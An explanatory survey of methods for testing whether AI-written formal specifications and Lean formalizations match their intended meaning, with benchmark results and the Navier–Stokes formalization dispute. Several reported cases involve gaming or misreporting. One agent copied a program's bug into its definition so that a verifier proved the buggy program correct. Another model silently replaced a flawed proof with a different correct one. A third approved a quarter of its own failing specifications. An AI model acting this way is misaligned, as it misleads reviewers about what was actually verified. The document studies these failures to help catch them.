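In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 for postconditions to 164 short Python problems and tested each on an average of 775 inputs, using a reference program to produce the correct outputs. To test whether the postconditions rejected incorrect programs, they collected ones that GPT-3.5 had written for the same problems and counted a program as rejected if it violated the postcondition on at least one input.

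When GPT-4 was prompted to write postconditions capturing a program's whole behavior, 63% of them accepted every correct output, and these rejected 85% of the incorrect programs on average. When it was prompted to capture only one aspect of the behavior, 77% accepted every correct output, but these rejected only 52% of the incorrect programs on average. Nearly half of the simpler postconditions included a check of the output's type, such as "the result is an integer", and postconditions with such a check rejected only 27% of the incorrect programs.

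Some of the incorrect programs were honest attempts that had failed, and in others GPT-3.5 had included an error because it was told to. The simpler postconditions rejected 52% of all the incorrect programs but only 40% of the honest failures. Deliberate errors are apparently easier to catch, so a test that relies on them makes a specification look stronger than it is.

Even hundreds of tests per problem left some errors undetected. Lahiri (2026), in *Neuro-Formal Verification*, took the postcondition with the highest rejection rate for each problem and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 100 more inputs. In 6 of the 122 problems where these tests ran to completion, the reference program violated a postcondition that had passed all the earlier tests. A search for proofs then found six more cases among the 103 problems that Lahiri kept. One postcondition, for a function that combines two strings of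 binary digits, requires the output to be as long as each input. If the inputs differ in length, no output can satisfy it. Lahiri treats these six as missing preconditions, since the problem writers may not have considered such inputs.

Tests can also reveal mistakes in human judgment. In one of the problems that Lahiri used in 2024, a program has to find the elements shared by two lists, such as [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10]. GPT-4's specification requires every element of the result to be in both lists and none to be repeated. Human reviewers had labeled it "strong", but it accepted two of five altered outputs, [4] and [5]. It doesn't require the result to include every shared element, so it would also accept the empty list. Lahiri found at least two more "strong" specifications that were too loose, among 64 that the method could handle.

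### Tests from programming contests

The largest of these experiments with recent models, *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026), gave AI agents 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and asked for a precondition and a postcondition for each in Verus, a verification system for Rust. It tests these specifications with "hacks", inputs that contestants submitted to make each other's programs fail. The precondition should reject any hack that Codeforces ruled invalid. If a hack is valid and the program's output is wrong, the postcondition should reject that output.

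One of their examples is a search for the leftmost position of a number in a sorted list. In [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], the number 20 first appears at position 1, counting from 0. A postcondition that only requires the list to contain 20 at the reported position also accepts position 3. A precondition that requires each element to be larger than the one before would reject this valid list because 20 repeats.

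On average, each problem has 158 cases that a specification should accept and 76 that it should reject. The table shows the share of problems on which a model's specification accepted every case it should, and the share on which it passed every test. The last column is calculated from these two shares.

| Model | Accepts all right cases | Passes all tests | Share of specifications accepting all right cases that fail a wrong one |
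|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% | 6% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% | 24% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% | 12% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% | 13% |

Testing only with right cases would therefore give an accepted-error rate of at least 6% for Gemini's specifications and 25% for GPT-5.3 Codex's. The true rates are higher if some wrong specifications pass every test. The last three models often failed because their code did not compile, so their low scores partly measure their ability to write valid Verus code.

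Writing a specification was often harder for GPT-5.3 Codex than writing the program. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems that have only one right output for each input and for which the model's specification was wrong. The model had solved 153 of them in Python. When it judged 191 of its own specifications that compiled but failed a test, it approved 49 (26%).

A tester can also use whole programs as test cases. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) presents a collection of 1,403 contest programs, with at most one correct and two incorrect solutions per problem. If a verifier proves that an incorrect program meets a specification, the specification is too loose.

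### Checking a logic puzzle against concrete instances

For a logic puzzle, the formalization is a list of constraints, and a test instance is a situation that a constraint should allow or forbid. Raza and Milic-Frayling, in *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, presented at the AI conference IJCAI in 2025, have a language model write both. In one puzzle from a law school admission test, six technicians repair radios, televisions and VCRs, and "Stacy does not repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs." The check has four steps:

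1. The model formalizes the whole puzzle, with each constraint marked and described in English.
2. For each description, the model writes one situation that fits it (Stacy repairs radios and Yolanda repairs televisions) and one that breaks it (both repair televisions).
3. The model translates both situations into logic.
4. A solver adds each situation to the formal constraint. The fitting one should be satisfiable and the other one unsatisfiable.

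Suppose the model had formalized the constraint as "there is some type of machine that Stacy and Yolanda do not both repair". Both could repair televisions without both repairing radios, so the solver finds the forbidden situation satisfiable and the check fails. If the formalization says "for every type of machine" instead, the check passes. The system can repair a failed formalization or try another one. If every constraint passes, along with some checks of form, the system marks its answer to the puzzle as verified.

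The table gives the results with GPT-4 on five collections of multiple-choice questions. The counts follow from the published percentages.

| Collection | Questions | Marked verified | Verified answers that differ from the answer key | Accuracy without the mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LSAT (law school tests) | 230 | 50 (21.7%) | 3 | 65% |
| FOLIO | 204 | 51 (25.0%) | 1 | 75% |
| LogicalDeduction | 300 | 131 (43.7%) | 0 | 82% |
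| PrOntoQA | 500 | 330 (66.0%) | 0 | 100% |
| ProofWriter | 600 | 451 (75.2%) | 6 | 96% |

Raza and Milic-Frayling attribute all ten differences to mistakes in the answer keys, and they confirmed the three law school answers against the original tests. By their count, every marked answer was correct, a precision of 100%. The mark is most useful on the law school questions, where unmarked answers were often wrong. But the precision there is based on only 50 cases, so the true error rate for marked answers could be nearly 6% (at 95% confidence). The mark did not help on PrOntoQA, because every unmarked answer was also correct.

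With the older GPT-3.5, the system marked only 121 answers, and 5 of these (4%) were wrong. In two cases, there were too few instances to expose the error. One of these formalizations treated "nice" and "kind" as the same property, and no instance described someone who was nice but not kind. In a third case, GPT-3.5 translated "Fiona is quiet" as "Fiona is not quiet" in both the constraint and the instance. The remaining two formalizations contained constraints that the puzzle does not state. The check is also weak at catching missing constraints, because the instances come from the constraints in the formalization, so no instance tests a sentence of the puzzle that the model skipped.

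The precision figures measure whether the answers were right, not whether the formalizations were. In a sample of failed checks, Raza and Milic-Frayling found that 77% of the formalizations were incorrect. If that share holds for the law school questions, at least 40% of the unmarked cases had an incorrect formalization but a right answer. Some of the 50 verified formalizations could therefore be wrong too.

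### The same verdict for different formulas

A formula can be satisfiable and still have the wrong meaning, as the reversed comparison sign in the September 2026 paper by Singh and colleagues shows. For the condition "the employee has more than 5 years of service", the correct formula years > 5 and the reversed formula years < 5 are both satisfiable, although no number satisfies both. A single test instance is enough to tell them apart, since an employee with 7 years of service satisfies the first and not the second.

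A score computed from the verdict alone is the same for any two formulas with the same verdict. Given a right and a wrong translation whose verdicts match, it therefore picks the right one no better than guessing would. Of the 950 machine translations in Singh and colleagues' test set, 260 differ from the reference in meaning but not in verdict.

They trained a language model to recognize such cases from the text and the formula. It ranked an equivalent translation above a non-equivalent one 96% of the time. But on a set of disputed cases, it correctly predicted how a panel of language models interpreted the text 68% of the time, compared with 78% for an ordinary language model judge. They had trained it to predict agreement with the reference, which sometimes differs from agreement with the text.

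### Fuzz testing, clausal coverage and a question for the user

*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, from July 2026, describes Monty, a system that combines tests with back-translation. It formalizes single sentences about Java methods, such as one saying that a new element inserted at a valid index of a list ends up at that index. A language model writes five candidate assertions, and Monty chooses among them in three stages.

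Monty first discards assertions that do not compile. It then runs the method on many automatically varied inputs (fuzz testing) and sorts the remaining assertions into those that hold in every run and those that fail or crash in at least one. Monty does not require every assertion to hold, because the code may contain a bug or the sentence may be wrong.

In the next stage, clausal coverage, a language model compares the original sentence with a back-translation, checking that each clause of one has a counterpart in the other, and gives a score from −1 to 1. Monty averages eight scores and discards candidates that average below 0.6. In the example, it discards a candidate that requires the index to be less than the size of the list, because a new element can also go at the end.

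If one remaining candidate held in every run and another did not, Monty uses active learning. It looks for a case where the two differ, such as inserting an empty value, and asks the user whether the intended assertion is true in that case.

The experiments cover 541 sentences about 22 Java classes. The table compares how often the language model's first answer was correct with how often the assertions that Monty returned were correct.

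| Sentences | GPT-oss, first answer | GPT-oss, Monty | Qwen2.5-Coder, first answer | Qwen2.5-Coder, Monty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 416 written by a model | 85.3% | 92.8% | 75.0% | 91.6% |
| 39 written by a person | 74.4% | 86.8% | 64.1% | 85.2% |
| 20 about code with bugs | 60.0% | 70.0% | 60.0% | 75.0% |
| 66 false or misleading | 54.5% | 61.3% | 16.7% | 22.7% |

Monty was least reliable on sentences that are false descriptions of the code, and these are the sentences that someone looking for bugs most needs to formalize correctly. The models tended to write assertions that looked valid, regardless of what the sentence meant.

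Monty had less room to improve on stronger models. On 96 of the sentences, GPT-5.5 got 11 wrong at the first attempt, and Monty returned 91 assertions, 4 of them wrong. For Claude Opus 4.8, errors fell only from 9 to 7. Clausal coverage alone was a weak signal. It ranked a correct candidate above an incorrect one about 66% of the time, compared with 62% for a model that judged the assertion directly.

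The experiments hardly tested active learning. Across both models in the table, there was a correct candidate to choose in only 31 cases, and active learning chose correctly in 26 of them. The "user" was a program with access to the reference assertion, so it never gave a wrong answer, although a real user might.

### Who supplies the right answers?

All of these tests need someone to say which outputs are right. One of Lahiri's 2024 test problems is to remove all elements with duplicates from a list. The intended output for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] was [1, 3, 4], but GPT-4 wrote a specification that keeps one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4]. Tests that came with the problem exposed the mistake. If GPT-4 had also written the tests, it would probably have listed [1, 2, 3, 4] as the right answer, and the specification would have passed.

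An existing program can supply the answers, but then its bugs count as correct behavior. In *Neuro-Formal Verification*, an AI agent had to define Python's `max` function formally so that a verifier could check a program for finding the largest element of a list. The program wrongly added 1 to the result. The agent copied the program's loop, including the extra 1, into its definition of `max`, and the verifier proved the program correct.

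Human testers also make mistakes. Lahiri found three specifications that failed because somebody had copied an expected answer incorrectly, in one case writing 25 instead of 125 for the cube of 5. Endres and colleagues used a Python problem about non-negative integers in which one test had a negative input, so a correct program could fail it. A failed test is therefore a reason to check the test as well as the specification.

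Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, argues that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is right, and that tools should make this easy. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that writes several candidate programs, finds an input on which they differ and asks the user whether a proposed output is right. If the task is to find the shared elements of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], TiCoder might propose [2, 2]. Answering "no" shows that the result should not contain repeats. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgments about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. Amazon's service similarly asks a reviewer whether a scenario generated by the solver should be possible.

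Users of such a tool do not need to know formal logic, but they see only the cases the tool selects. If every candidate program wrongly keeps one copy of each duplicated number, the candidates all give the same output for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], so TiCoder has no basis for selecting that input. A user could catch the mistake by writing even one test before seeing any candidates.

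## Statements that rest on thousands of lines of definitions: the AI-generated theorems of 2026

Few people can tell whether a definition from research mathematics is right, though most can say what a sorting program should return for [3, 1, 2]. This became a practical problem in 2026, when AI agents began to prove theorems whose statements alone depend on thousands of lines of code. Kevin Buzzard discusses several of these theorems in his November post on Xena and lists questions to ask about an AI-generated Lean project, including whether the formal and informal statements match and then whether the code compiles.

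### What a reader would have to check

The largest project formalizes the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry. For example, the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem lists them: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups, sixteen infinite families "of Lie type" and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that AI agents under human direction produced a Lean version in 24 days. This version has 43.1 million lines, about 17 times as many as Mathlib, which has 2.5 million according to Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026).

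Nearly all of those lines are proof, which nobody has to read to know what the theorem claims. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, a library that AI agents write, and Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 of these contain the definitions that matter. Those definitions include most of the sporadic groups, which Mathlib doesn't define yet. People audit the roadmaps that direct work on Tau Ceti, and new code goes through review, but Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the sporadic group definitions.

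Stating the Hodge conjecture, which concerns shapes defined by polynomial equations, takes even more code. A formal statement proposed for *Formal Conjectures* relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. One of the definitions Mathlib lacks is the cycle class map, which assigns a topological quantity to each smaller shape inside a given one.

OpenAI's October release contains mismatches that are much easier to find. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code in its 722 papers. In about 38 of these (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems, but anyone told only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it does. Buzzard has no reason to believe that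 the remaining projects would fail his tests, but nobody has yet run the tests on many of them.

Even compiling the code can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He could compile the proof only after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### How to test a definition

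A person who can't follow a definition line by line can still test it:

- Compute known examples. The faulty `IsPrime` from the section on back-translation fails as soon as somebody tries the number 1.
- Prove facts that the right object must satisfy. The real numbers, for instance, form an ordered field in which every nonempty set with an upper bound has a least one. Any two structures with these properties are isomorphic (the same up to renaming their elements), so a new definition of the real numbers that has them must be right.
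- Prove that the new definition is equivalent to an established one. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, gives the example of a group. Textbooks often require every element to have an inverse on both sides, while Lean's definition asks only for a left inverse. The two definitions are equivalent, because a left inverse in a group is always a right inverse too.

An equivalence proof can fail even when both definitions are legitimate. *Mathlib as a source of definitions* (Chow, 2025) mentions the Fourier transform, which different fields scale by different constants. A formula that is right under one convention can be off by a constant factor under another, so a reviewer also has to know which convention the source uses.

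The Liquid Tensor Experiment, a Lean project that predates current AI systems, shows how much a short statement can depend on its definitions. In December 2020, the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of a theorem of his and Dustin Clausen's. He later wrote that while looking for the proof he had been unable to keep all its objects in his "RAM". About a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists completed the check in July 2022. Commelin and Topaz, who led the project, describe their method in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics* (2023).

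The theorem says that if 0 < p′ < p ≤ 1, then

Extⁱ(M(S), V) = 0 for every i ≥ 1.

Here S is a kind of infinite or finite set called profinite, M(S) is a space of measures on S that depends on p′, and V is a p-Banach space, a generalization of a standard notion from analysis. Extⁱ measures an obstruction to building larger objects out of two given ones, so the theorem says that a certain obstruction never occurs. A Lean statement could have exactly this form and still be nearly worthless if one of the definitions behind it were wrong. A skeptical reader could try the following tests:

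- A faulty Ext that always gave zero would make the theorem trivial. For the ordinary abelian groups ℤ/2 and ℤ, Ext¹ has two elements, so a general definition should give that result.
- If nothing satisfied the Lean definition of a p-Banach space, the theorem would be vacuous. The real numbers, with a suitable measure of size, should satisfy it.
- If M(S) were always zero, the theorem would again be trivial. For a set of n points, a measure is just a list of n real numbers, so M(S) should have dimension n.

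Commelin and Topaz organize such projects around "abstraction boundaries", which separate an object's behavior from its construction. In their "spec driven development", a contributor picks a target, such as a definition or theorem, and where appropriate writes down the properties it should have. The team then breaks the target into simpler parts and treats each part the same way. Others can use the stated properties before the construction is finished. A list of proved properties can also be much easier for a reviewer to read than the construction.

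They use abductive reasoning, or inference to the best explanation of what one observes, to judge whether formal mathematics matches informal mathematics. If a definition has every property that mathematicians expect of Ext, the best explanation is that it defines Ext. This evidence is strong when few other objects have the same properties, as with the real numbers, and weak when many do.

A few properties are enough to confirm that a sporadic group has been defined correctly. In *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, Höhn (2026) constructs 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and eight of the infinite families, and proves how many elements each group has and which of the groups are simple. The smallest sporadic group, M₁₁, has 7,920 elements. By the classification of finite simple groups, any simple group with that many elements is M₁₁, so proving the size and simplicity of the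 group shows that its definition is right.

Some simple groups outside the sporadic list have the same order as another simple group. For example, the alternating group on eight symbols and PSL₃(4) both have 20,160 elements. A tester can tell them apart by counting the conjugacy classes of elements of order 2, since the alternating group has two and PSL₃(4) has one. Höhn also requires that a construction never assume the order or simplicity it is supposed to establish, because a definition that included them would pass the tests automatically.

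### When a proof is evidence for its statement

Buzzard writes that Axiom's proof of the classification is by far the strongest evidence that the theorem is stated correctly. For example, if Tau Ceti's definition of M₁₁ described some other group by mistake, the real M₁₁ would still be a finite simple group. Unless it appeared elsewhere on the list, the theorem would be false, and Lean should not accept a proof of it.

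A counting argument takes this further. Suppose that each of the 26 sporadic definitions describes a single group, that the infinite families are defined correctly, and that the file uses the usual definition of a finite simple group. Then each of the 26 real sporadic groups must match one of the 26 definitions. No two of these groups are isomorphic, so each definition matches exactly one of them. The only mistake still possible is that some of the definitions have the wrong names.

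The argument fails if an infinite family is too large. PSL₂(3), a group with 12 elements, belongs to the same general family as PSL₃(4) but is not simple. If the formal list included it, every finite simple group would still be on the list, so the theorem would remain true and provable. A family that accidentally covered all finite groups would make the theorem trivial. That is unlikely here, because the agents would probably have found a much shorter proof. A few extra groups, however, would hardly have changed their work. A proof that every group on the list is simple would rule out non-simple groups like PSL₂(3). Höhn treats this as a separate task from proving that the list is complete.

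In general, a proof rules out mistakes that make a statement false but not mistakes that make it too weak. Suppose somebody formalizes 100 true theorems, and 80 of the formal statements are faithful, 10 are false because of a slip, and 10 are too weak. A good prover might prove 72 of the faithful statements, none of the false ones and all the weak ones. Then 10 of the 82 proved statements (12%) would be unfaithful, compared with 20% of the original 100.

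If the theorems are so hard that the prover can prove only four of the faithful statements but still proves the ten weak ones, 10 of its 14 successes (71%) are proofs of the wrong statement. An unexpected proof of a famous open problem is therefore a reason to reread the statement. In December 2025, Rute's *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* opened a discussion among Lean users about such proofs, partly because amateurs had begun to use Lean to show that their proofs were correct.

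Axiom's proof is better evidence than these last figures suggest, because the classification was already a theorem and the agents had a published proof to follow. The Hodge conjecture has no such proof, so until somebody proves it, the 10,000 lines of definitions in its formal version need separate tests. If someone quickly proved or disproved the formal version, the first thing to suspect would be a wrong definition.

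### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes formalization

In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time (blow-up). OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean version. Willison (2026), in a blog post of the same title, quotes OpenAI's account that GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to formalize the proof after other agents had found it.

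The following month, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argued that the Lean code gives no guarantee that the written proof is correct. Three questions are easy to confuse here:

| Question | Answer for Navier–Stokes |
|---|---|
| Does Lean accept a proof of the formal theorem? | Yes, and Bastounis and colleagues accept the theorem as correct. |
| Does the formal theorem match the announced one? | They do not dispute this. |
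| Does the Lean proof follow the written proof? | Not everywhere. They found two places where it differs. |

The first question also depends on Lean itself. Buzzard mentions a soundness bug in Lean that its chief developer wrote about in August 2026. Bugs of this kind can let a false statement pass, and using a second checking program reduces the risk. The second question depends on the details of the claim. Hales describes the theorem as blow-up "with forcing", so the formal statement should allow an outside force on the fluid, and citing the theorem for a fluid with no such force would be a mistake.

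Bastounis and colleagues illustrate the third question with a school exercise, which is to prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, while the polynomial is 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the resulting proof, but the original argument is still wrong.

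The first mismatch in the Navier–Stokes proof is an estimate about an operation N⁻¹, which undoes a derivative in a fixed direction. Write ‖F‖ₘ for the largest value that F or any of its derivatives up to order m takes. The two versions are

- written proof: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

where C and K may depend on m. The Lean version is weaker, because it uses one more derivative of F to control the same result.

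The written version also seems to be right. F is a sum of waves, each with a frequency k that is a pair of whole numbers. A bound on m + 4 derivatives limits the size of the wave at frequency k to a constant times (1 + |k|)^−(m+4). Undoing N multiplies this by at most a constant times 1 + |k|, according to an earlier bound in OpenAI's paper, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by about |k|ᵐ. The result is at most a constant times (1 + |k|)⁻³, and the sum of these terms over all pairs of whole numbers is finite. The Lean proof uses one more derivative to get the exponent −4, which also makes the sum finite. F has derivatives of every order, so the extra one is always available, and the Lean proof reaches the final theorem without the written version's sharper estimate.

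The second mismatch is in the part of the proof that shows two solutions must be the same. The written proof bounds a pressure term using one measure of how far the two velocities differ. The Lean proof also uses the rate at which this difference varies in space, and it reaches its bound by different inequalities. Neither bound obviously implies the other. The Lean bound is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every time rather than at almost every time.

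In both cases GPT-6 Astra, which had produced the formalization, described the mismatch after about three minutes. Bastounis and colleagues had told it which step worried them, so this doesn't show that the model would have found the mismatch unprompted. They also checked the two passages by hand, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

The mismatches are no reason to doubt that blow-up occurs. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the written estimate with m + 4 derivatives can't cite the Lean code as verification of it, and a referee still has to check the written argument. OpenAI's repository describes its contents as formalizations of the "results" in the paper, which is accurate if "results" means the main theorem but not if it means every lemma. Neither OpenAI nor the Lean community seems to have published a substantive reply to the criticism.

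Axiom was more open about such differences. Its agents followed the published proof of the classification and had to resolve 34 noteworthy problems in the process. The most substantial involved the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, refers to a paper that explains the flaw in the published argument and the different route that the Lean proof takes. A formalization can thus expose errors in a written proof, provided that somebody records where the two differ.

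### What the result on ambiguity rules out

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about translation, which they summarize by saying that faithful autoformalization is harder than any computational problem. Their example is a textbook that defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers. The book then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The remark is trivial if n exists, but if the equation has a solution for every choice of n, the remark refers to an undefined r.

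For the equation x + y − n = 0, no such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, a convention like the one for division by zero. A model that uses this function gets n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the remark. Trying to prove that the set is nonempty is a simple test that exposes the mistake, because the attempt will fail.

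According to the theorem, no program can decide, for every equation of this kind, whether n exists. Alan Turing proved a similar result about the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. Bastounis and colleagues show that even a machine that could answer all halting questions would fail on their problem, and that more elaborate definitions make the problem harder still. Therefore, no translator can always either give a faithful translation or correctly report that none exists.

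This still allows a program to decline to answer. For instance, it could accept a definition only with a Lean proof that the defined number exists, a fact most textbooks prove anyway. It would then never rely on a default value in such a definition, but it would reject some good definitions because it could not find the proof.

The theorem also depends on what counts as a translation. Lean can express "there is a smallest such n, and the number r defined from it satisfies the identity" whether or not such an n exists. If no such n exists, the formal statement is false, but it is arguably still a faithful version of a mistaken text. Bastounis and colleagues hold that such a text has no faithful translation, and much of the difficulty comes from that requirement. Human translators can't decide every case either. The result therefore doesn't show how often a model will misformalize an ordinary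 paper.

Bastounis and colleagues cite a library from Meta with about 45,000 Lean declarations from 26 textbooks. Hales lists it among the milestones of 2026, as the formalization of "a large part" of those books. But when Jack McCarthy, a Lean user, examined the formalization of one book, he could not find a single formalized statement without a fatal error. Meta had reported that 56% of that book's target statements were formalized, and had relied mainly on other AI models to check that the statements were faithful.

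### Advice for readers and authors

In their practical guide, Liehr and colleagues advise mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements, which takes far less time than learning to write proofs. The three authors and their colleagues practiced by asking a language model for two Lean versions of the same theorem, one from Mathlib and one with a subtle error, and trying to identify the wrong one. This game trains people to notice errors in a statement of a few lines, but it helps less when the statement rests on 5,600 lines of definitions.

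Several tools make longer statements easier to inspect. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* shows statements from research papers next to their Lean versions and lets readers click through to the definitions. It warns that people still have to verify whether the statements are faithful. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, released in November 2026, has some 16 million lines. It links every Lean declaration to its source passage in a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry.

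A program called *Comparator* solves a narrower problem. Someone writes the intended statement in one file, the challenge file, and the program confirms that the theorem in a second file has exactly the same statement, uses only permitted axioms and has a valid proof. A reviewer can then ignore the second file, however long it is. The program can also run a second kernel to guard against a bug in the first. But it can't check whether the statement in the challenge file is the one the author intended. OpenAI's Lean theorem for paper 194 is in a folder of challenge files, and Comparator would accept a proof of Corollary 5.4 without reporting that the paper's main theorem is missing.

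In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalization but object to calls to do it as fast as possible. They warn that a badly run effort would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage.

An independent formalization would further check these statements, but nobody seems to have formalized any of them a second time and published a comparison. Someone could start with Höhn's 15 sporadic groups. Each comes with a Lean proof that it is finite and simple, so Axiom's theorem applies to it and gives an isomorphism with some group on Tau Ceti's list. If they also proved how many elements the groups on that list have, they could use those numbers to check whether Höhn's M₁₁ matches the entry with the same name. Both projects would first have to run on the same version of Lean. The comparison would leave out eleven sporadic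 groups, including the largest, the Monster.
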